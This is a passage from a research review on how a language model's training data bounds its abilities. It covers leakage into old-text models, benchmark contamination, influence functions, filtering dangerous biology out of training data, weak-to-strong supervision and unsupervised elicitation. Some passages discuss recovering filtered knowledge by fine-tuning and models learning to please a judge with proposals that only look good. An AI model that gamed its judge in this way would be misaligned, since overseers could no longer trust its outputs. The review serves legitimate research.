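| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM fails to recall 94% of the events it could have read about, so it would presumably also fail to recall most events that had leaked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the test works only for models with good recall.

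They traced two of the leaks to their source. Their largest collection of books gives each work one date, which for a periodical can be the year it began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got through because the series started in 1882. An early version of TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a journal of the House of Representatives that started in 1789.

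Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had a harder task, because the available collections of classical Chinese have no publication dates. He first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model the reign names of the Qing emperors up to 1840, it correctly supplied the next one, which began in 1851. He re-dated the books, deleted suspicious paragraphs and trained a new model, which did not supply that name. But when he searched the cleaned text for signs of later writing that his filters had not checked for, he still found some, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

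Liu also tested what surprisal can detect, using smaller models that differed in their training text. Adding court records from after 1820 and 113 other late books made a model's training text only 2.7% larger but visibly lowered the model's surprisal at later events, starting in the decade when the new records began. Surprisal can therefore detect a substantial body of later text, but none of his tests would have revealed the late material he found by searching.

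Small leaks are the main worry for a test like the one Hassabis proposed. A few pages from a 1920 physics textbook would hardly change an average over historical events, but they could contain the answer the model is supposed to find. The risk probably also grows with model size, because larger models tend to memorize more of the text that appears only once or twice in their training data. If a large model did produce general relativity, somebody would have to search all of its training text for descriptions of the theory, including those that never name it, before the result meant much.

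### Other reasons for failure

Leaks of later text into the training data can make an old-text model look more capable than it is, but they cannot explain its failures. Those failures could have several causes besides the cutoff.

One is the amount of text. The 260 billion tokens behind talkie are about 4% of what Olmo 3 received in pretraining, and TypewriterLM had only 54 billion, which it went through about two and a half times. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, but the supply of old text is finite. (Removing a single topic from modern text avoids this shortage.)

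The text is also poor in quality, because nearly all of it comes from scanned pages and the software that converts scans to characters makes many mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-transcribed versions of the same texts and found that, for the same computation, the machine-read version gave only 30% of the performance of the human-transcribed one. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Garbled punctuation could be especially harmful for learning to program, because one wrong character can break a program. Newer software based on language models reads scans more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the training data.

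Tests written in modern English put these models at a further disadvantage. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues kept only scenes that would make sense in an earlier century, such as cooking and fishing, and had a current model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The change in talkie's score was too small to be meaningful. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions that made no sense in 1930 from knowledge tests roughly halved the gap between talkie and its twin.

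Then there is the training that teaches a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but afterwards used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. The 7-billion-parameter version came out of this writing in bulleted lists, as chatbots do. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted an answer only if its words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from common words such as "the", though Claude wrote the questions for their first thousand examples. TypewriterLM still followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, whose fine-tuning used answers written freely by modern models. So developers can reduce this influence, but doing without it entirely is difficult, and a model that answers badly may know more than it can express. In *Chronologic*,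 the talkie base model came out ahead of the other models in every category when the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to possible answers. When it had to write the answers itself, it scored 20 on knowledge, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. (Part of its advantage in the first comparison comes from style, since a modern model may find an authentic old sentence improbable just because of its wording.)

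These problems leave talkie weak even at things its data covers. It recalls about a third of the historical events from before its cutoff under the strict criterion. Asked to imagine 2026, it predicted steamships that would take ten days from London to New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. Its HellaSwag score of 49.8% is roughly that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Nobody would have expected GPT-2 XL to make discoveries in physics, whatever its training data. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 discovered general relativity either, so even a far more capable model could fail the test for reasons other than its data.

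The Python result is more informative than a failure in physics because the modern twin serves as a control, showing what the same network can do when its training data covers the task. Researchers could create a similar control for physics by training two models of the same size, one on text up to 1900 and the other on text up to 1930, which includes explanations of the photoelectric effect, and giving both the same observations. If neither model can explain them, the earlier model's failure is not evidence about discovery. If only the later model succeeds, the missing text is the likely cause of the earlier model's failure, and repeating the comparison with larger pairs of models would show whether the gap closes.

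## Tracing skills in large models to their data, and removing that data

A cutoff date removes everything written after it, including text unrelated to the skill under study. Researchers who have a modern model's training text can be more selective. They can count how often a fact or a kind of task appears in the text and compare the count with the model's accuracy. They can also delete one topic, train a new model on the rest, and test what it can't do that the original could. Deletion takes far more computation than counting, but only deletion shows directly that the data produced the skill.

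### Counting facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on those facts.

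*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models trained on captioned images. Accuracy on a concept, such as a bird species, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in the training data, so steady improvement takes exponentially more data.

Models have grown a great deal since, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that failures on rare knowledge persist even though average performance has improved. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small language model, on two standard sets of questions. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in its pretraining data as on those whose answers were rare. An even smaller version showed no such effect, perhaps because it had too little capacity to memorise much.

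Accuracy also rose with frequency when the prompt included evidence for the answer and the model hardly needed to remember anything, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Questions with common answers may be easier, or the model may read familiar names more reliably, but counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

Extra thinking helps models answer factual questions mainly when a question requires several facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with thinking switched on and off, and found that switching it on raised accuracy for most of them, especially on questions of this kind. But thinking for longer was not yet an effective way to improve answers to knowledge questions. A model that has never read when a library opened cannot work out the year by reasoning for longer.

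### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Frequency matters even for tasks that require no facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that one can predict where language models will fail from the fact that they learned to predict text. They should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task has a fixed procedure. Decoding a cipher, for example, takes the same steps whatever the message is. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to the summary in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

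In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They report that the model did much better but showed the same pattern. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

They also compared common and rare versions of a task. Forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words is common on the web, while using the second letters is rare. Earlier models did far worse on at least some of the rare versions. On the two versions of the acronym task, o1 scored 100% and 99.9%, but it used far more thinking tokens on the rare one. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.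 The original tests had therefore been too easy for o1 to reveal some of the difference.

These results fit the weak form of the claim about distance. Here the additional requirement is computation, measured in thinking tokens. Sometimes more computation isn't enough. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) gave GPT-5 small programs in a standard form and in an unconventional one. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unconventional form but was less accurate, and raising the token limit did not solve the problem.

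Nobody seems to have published a full repetition of the cipher and acronym tests on newer reasoning models. OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-4, o1 or GPT-5, so "rare" here means rare in ordinary web text. Nobody outside the company can check how many ciphers or reversed lists its reinforcement learning included.

### Near-duplicates in meaning

Because Olmo 3's training data is open, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search it for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark problems. A training example counts as one if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark problem. For instance, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single plain list. The training data contained a function that does this with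 different variable names and a somewhat different method, so a search for matching phrases would miss it.

The researchers took a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A neural network converted each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. For each benchmark problem, the researchers kept the closest 0.1% of training texts and had a language model judge 100 of them from each dataset. A stronger model then checked the matches.

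They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The filters developers normally use to keep test problems out of training data caught very few of these duplicates, and the best single method removed 6.5%.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some real duplicates and they did not search everything. But false matches would inflate the figures. If one unrelated text in a hundred got past both judges, about 63% of problems would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates, which is too many for false matches to explain, but the CodeForces figure is less secure.

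To find out whether such duplicates affect scores, they split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the problems in one half. They tested it on the other half, and on a related benchmark as a control. MuSR poses reasoning problems as stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives the range where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

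| Benchmark | Unseen half, before | After exact copies of the other half | After semantic duplicates of the other half | Related benchmark, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

On the MuSR benchmark, training a model on 125 problems raised its score on 125 others by about 20 points but did not improve its performance on a separate set of detective puzzles. Fine-tuning on texts that resembled MuSR problems without duplicating them barely helped. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model improves on the benchmark but not on related ones.

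The evidence for "shallow" is thinner than the evidence for the gain. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. With MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP itself. ZebraLogic showed no benefit from semantic duplicates, but about half of its test problems were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word, which muddies the comparison. (The Olmo team has since corrected that.)

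Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates per problem. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem, so they made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems and put them among 10,000 fine-tuning examples. In Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, scores on the unseen half were 10 to 11 points higher than those of models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. Also, because the researchers duplicated all 125 problems at once, one training example in twenty was a duplicate of a test problem.

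Even so, a few hundred examples of the right kind can raise a benchmark score considerably. Chollet described developers doing this deliberately, but here it could have happened by accident.

### Documents that show a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from a model's answers and worked back to its data. Ideally, one would delete a document, train the model again and see whether a given answer had become less likely. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

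$$I(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is its loss on document x. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves as the parameters change. Read from the right, the formula first estimates how giving the document extra weight in training would shift the parameters, and then how much that shift would change the probability of the answer.

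They ranked 5 million pretraining documents in this way for two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions involving simple mathematics. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

The answers to factual questions appeared among the most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, but some answers were present in the collection of 5 million documents. A search of part of it found documents containing the answer to one of the steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank among the most influential.

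The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For example, the slope of the line from (1, 2) to (3, 8) is the difference in height, 6, divided by the difference across, 2. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave this method as a formula or as code. The same documents tended to be influential for every slope question, even when the numbers differed. By contrast, a document that was influential for one factual question usually wasn't influential for another.

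Ruis and colleagues searched only a small sample of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside that sample, which could contain the answers. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant, and partly because questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not produce the same pattern. They also chose kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so the study provides no evidence about harder problems.

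Whether this result supports the claim that data bounds a model's abilities depends on whether the bound applies to answers or methods. These models go beyond the answers in their data whenever they work out a slope that nobody has written down. They do so using methods from the data, but a single method covers an unlimited number of questions. The three-digit addition example has the same ambiguity.

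It also blurs the line between contamination and learning. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a duplicate includes any training example that poses a more general version of a test problem. Code for calculating slopes would then be a duplicate of every slope question, so they would treat as a benchmark flaw what Ruis and colleagues treat as evidence of reasoning. Such documents are no problem for someone who just wants slopes calculated, but they matter to someone who wants to know how the model would do on a problem for which no document gives the method. Ruis and colleagues found little evidence that documents carry over between different kinds of problem. Those that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic or equations.

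### Deleting a topic

Most research on deleting training data aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their stronger filter dropped the 8% to 9% of documents that contained two or more terms from a list of technical words. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each.

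When models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed topic. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Those questions are a poor measure of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

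A low score could also mean that the test failed to elicit knowledge the model has, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to bring it out by fine-tuning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models that had been trained on unfiltered data and then had the knowledge suppressed. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in the suppressed models but not in the filtered ones. The filtered models also resisted recovery when fine-tuned on 305 million tokens about the topic itself. They apparently had little hidden knowledge.

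The filtered models still did well on questions about the removed topic when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers had written those questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the result shows that the models could still read and use a text, but not that they could reason about the subject like a specialist.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered data more precisely, targeting individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An article about farming, for example, might lose only a clause about food poisoning. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a placeholder or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

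Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions after the training data was filtered. Performance fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities. The filtered models' free answers to common health questions were a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's according to the paper's text, or up to twenty times less correct according to a caption. For example, one filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

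The effect grew with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million parameters upwards and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens hidden, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that model had used. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably rough. If computation grows with the square of model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest, so the estimate presumably extends the trend line to models smaller than any they trained.

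The gap should widen at first, because a larger unfiltered model learns more medicine while a filtered one has little medicine to learn from. But larger models also learn more from each example, and in the fine-tuning tests they caught up using less medical text relative to their pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently large model might pick up a topic from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. GPT-2 similarly learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford's trend stops at 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size.

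### Knowledge and reasoning

For knowledge, the deletion results support something close to the strong form of the claim about distance. Many medical facts can't be worked out from other subjects. Physics and history don't reveal which drug treats which infection, so a model without the medical text has to guess. The exceptions would be facts that follow from others, and the small loss in biology suggests that neighbouring subjects share some material.

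Neither experiment removed a method of reasoning, so the models' continued skill in other subjects doesn't show that reasoning is independent of particular data. Text about law, engineering and cookery also contains examples of weighing evidence, comparing cases and following steps, and the filters left nearly all of it in place. Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that a filter for reasoning would have to remove every document that demonstrates a method, whatever its subject.

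Experiments that add data instead of deleting it provide some further evidence about where skills come from. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary text. The sequences contained no facts about the world, but they improved what the models later learned from language, code and mathematics. Reasoning and knowledge can therefore come partly from different data. But *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of sequence improved different abilities, so reasoning skills appear to depend on their training data too. In ordinary text, the data that teaches reasoning is spread across nearly every subject, which may be why deleting one subject harms reasoning so little.

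## Skills for which there is no labelled data

The medical exams, puzzles and slope questions in those experiments had answer keys, so researchers could see at once what a model had gained or lost. Many skills, such as judging research ideas, have no answer key. If a funder can fund only one of two proposals, nobody can find out which idea was better without carrying out both projects.

Without labels, developers cannot train this skill directly, because no score tells the training procedure which of a model's judgements to make more likely. Nor can they tell whether a model already has the skill. They also can't separate good judgement from something that resembles it, such as a liking for proposals that sound impressive to a judge. (Persuasion is an exception among open-ended skills, since researchers can count how many listeners change their minds.)

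### Experts and citations as substitute labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to build an answer key from expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with 77% agreement.

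The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of those pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have done no better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models at general agentic tasks, scored near chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

An answer key like this also limits what a high score can mean. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is 77% when $a$ is about 87%. A model with perfect judgement would match the key only about 87% of the time, and a model that scored 95% would be reproducing some of the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers favour the same fashionable ideas, their mistakes aren't independent, and their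 agreement overstates their accuracy.

Citations are a substitute that is easier to collect. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citation data to judge research ideas. Its judgements carried over to papers from later years and to fields outside its training data, and its advantage remained when the researchers compared papers with similar topics, dates and institutional backgrounds. The researchers then used it as the judge in training a second model to propose ideas. But citations measure attention, so testing the model on later papers can confirm only that it predicts what scientists will cite. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the original papers. These scores are closer to a measure of quality, but they still reflect only the reviewers'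 opinions.

Training a model on a judge's ratings risks rewarding proposals that only look good. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. A judge who went mainly by presentation would overrate the AI proposals, and a model trained to please that judge would learn to write well-presented proposals.

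### Lacking a skill and failing to show it

A model that picks the better of two proposals only half the time may lack the skill, or the prompt may fail to elicit it. A base model is trained on many papers, along with later papers that confirm or refute them. It may be able to predict which kinds of project succeed, yet answer as a polite reviewer would.

Developers who have labels can tell these cases apart by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred labelled pairs. That is probably too few to teach research judgement from nothing, but it may be enough to show the model what they want. A sudden improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. O'Brien and colleagues used fine-tuning in much this way to check that their models, trained on filtered data, really lacked the biology that had been removed. Without labels, developers can neither run this test nor measure its result.

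Developers need data that teaches the skill if the model lacks it, but if the model already has the skill, they need only a way to bring it out, and even very poor labels may be enough.

### Weak-to-strong training

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested how poor the labels can be and still be useful. They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

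First they fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gives an estimate of the best it can do. Their measure is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

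Suppose the weak supervisor picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time. A strong model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same model trained on true labels gets 80%. The share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A strong model that copied its supervisor exactly would get 60%, so its share would be zero.

A student can beat its supervisor for much the same reason that the chess networks beat the players they learned from. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the only pattern in its labels is the merit of the proposals, so the student learns to judge merit. If the supervisor mistakenly favours longer proposals, its labels also reflect length, and the student may learn to judge that instead. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Its accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as it began to imitate the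 supervisor's errors.

On 22 language tasks with right and wrong answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where larger students recovered a smaller share. They were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Of the three kinds of task, this one is most like choosing between research proposals.

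Burns and colleagues also warned that the successes might overstate how well the method works. Their models were pretrained on text in which people perform such tasks at full human ability, so the skill may have been unusually easy to bring out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical analysis, supports the idea that weak labels bring out features a model learned in pretraining.

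Researchers have since recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat task and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, neither of which they had used to develop it. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system.

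The agents reached 97% with the help of true labels. They could send each idea to a server and get back the share of the gap it recovered, which can't be computed without those labels. The student never trained on the labels, but the agents used the scores to choose a method. Research proposals have no such labels, so nobody could run the same search on them. Researchers would have to develop a method on a labelled task and hope that it carries over. The agents' method carried over to mathematics but not to Claude Sonnet 4.

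### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that fine-tunes a model without a supervisor, on labels it generates itself. They reasoned that if a set of labels expresses a concept the model already understands, the model should be able to predict each label from all the others.

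Suppose D is a set of pairs of research proposals, each with a label stating whether the first is better. The method scores the whole set:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is a pair of proposals and $y_i$ its label. The sum measures how much probability the pretrained model assigns to each label, given all the other labelled pairs. If it assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 labels, the sum is about −11, whereas at 60% it is about −51. The term I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A, and α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. Without I(D), the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label, which would be useless but very predictable.

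A thousand pairs allow $2^{1000}$ sets of labels, far too many to try, so the method searches for a good one step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and chooses the one with the best score.
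4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last rule stops the search from getting stuck with a poor early set. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has about an 82% chance of being accepted at the start and a 17% chance after 2,560 steps. The search can also return to an example and relabel it. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

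The researchers tested the method on three tasks, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were recognising false answers that reflect common misconceptions, checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and deciding which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. Models trained on labels they generated themselves did as well as models trained on true labels on the first two tasks, and beat models trained on human labels on the third. That last comparison somewhat favoured the self-labelled models, because each human label in the training data was one person's opinion, while the test used the majority vote of four people.

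In another test, the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. It got 80% right, the same as with true labels, while human annotators got 60%. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores chatbot answers, without human labels. It reached 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model, although a third reward model, rather than people, judged them.

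The method did no better than chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems containing the word "sun" and told the model only to pick the better poem. A language model can easily notice the word, so it had the skill and knowledge it needed, but it had no indication that the researchers wanted poems containing "sun". Wen and colleagues conclude that the method brings out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning concepts it readily uses when processing the task.

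For research proposals, the most salient concept of "better" could be "well written", and labels based on that would be perfectly coherent. Long proposals are also a problem, because many labelled examples have to fit into the model's input at once. The method still relies partly on human judgement. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls it semi-supervised, because the labels get their coherence from a model that has already trained on a vast amount of text.

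### Test sets without the convenient properties

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test sets made such methods look better than they are. In those sets, nothing was more salient to the model than whether an answer was true, right and wrong answers were about equally common, and every question had a definite answer. The researchers built test sets that lacked each of these properties.

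To add a distraction, the researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. They also tested whether the methods could label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

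To test classes of unequal size, they used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 50%. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method without labels exceeded 75%. A method trained on labels for a trivial task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with the larger Llama model but only 67% with the smaller one.

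The last set mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, mentions a method that marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

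Canavan and colleagues tested a stand-in for Internal Coherence Maximization, not the full method. The stand-in needs less compute. It repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous answers, and in earlier work it had produced labels of similar accuracy. They did not test any weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the model. The full method might therefore perform better, though nothing in its scoring rule favours truth over another concept that is equally coherent and more salient.

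Judging research ideas probably involves all three difficulties. Style and fashion are salient, good ideas are much rarer than bad ones, and for some pairs of ideas there may be no fact about which is better. Canavan and colleagues worry most that a method could fail in such a setting without anybody noticing, because people would use it where they had no labels to check it against.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

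Developers might avoid the problem if skills transfer from one area to another. Training on mathematics, where a verifier can mark each answer, might also improve a model's judgement in areas without answers to mark. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happens for ordinary conversation, an open-ended skill.

Earlier comparisons had changed the questions and the type of reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Each run started from the same 4-billion-parameter base model and used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning procedure. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw a correct answer. The table shows the main results, with conversation scores given as the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the answer to a reference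 answer.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat gave 93% of the improvement on MATH500 that training on mathematics did. Skills transferred less in the other direction. Training on mathematics with a verifier gave 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Changing only the reward on the mathematics prompts made little difference, so most of the remaining gap in conversation closed only when the prompts were open-ended. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the order stayed the same with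 a different judge model.

Training on a thousand chat prompts was enough to produce most of the gain in mathematics, which suggests that the training mainly brought out an ability the base model already had. Some of the gain in conversation from training on mathematics may have a similar explanation, because almost any training of this sort teaches a base model to answer questions.

The study gives less reason for optimism about unlabelled skills than the transfer from chat to mathematics might suggest, because the reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences, which are labels. Such labels are easy to collect, since anybody can say which of two answers they prefer. The conversation tests also measure preference, as judged by a model, so answers that merely sound right could raise both the reward and the test score. Yin and colleagues found that the advantage of chat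 training remained after they corrected for length and formatting, so those two features cannot be the whole explanation.

### Which form of the claim survives

The blog posts are a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that a model cannot acquire a skill without a reliable score for it. Nobody gave the model a score for guessing an author's gender, and it did better than people when the researchers checked it against what the authors had reported about themselves. (Its pretraining text probably included posts whose authors mention their gender, but those are not scores for the task.)

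The weak form, that such skills merely take far more resources, fits the evidence better. Weak supervision worked worst on human preferences, and models that lead on checkable tasks do little or no better than guessing on Baig and colleagues' proposals. The second result is less certain because it rests on only 92 pairs and an answer key made of opinions. The best supported part is that these skills are hard to measure, because every method here that brought out a skill without labels needed labels to show that it had worked. A laboratory could get real labels for research ideas by funding both proposals in a random sample of pairs and comparing the results, but this would take several years and a great deal of money.

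## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

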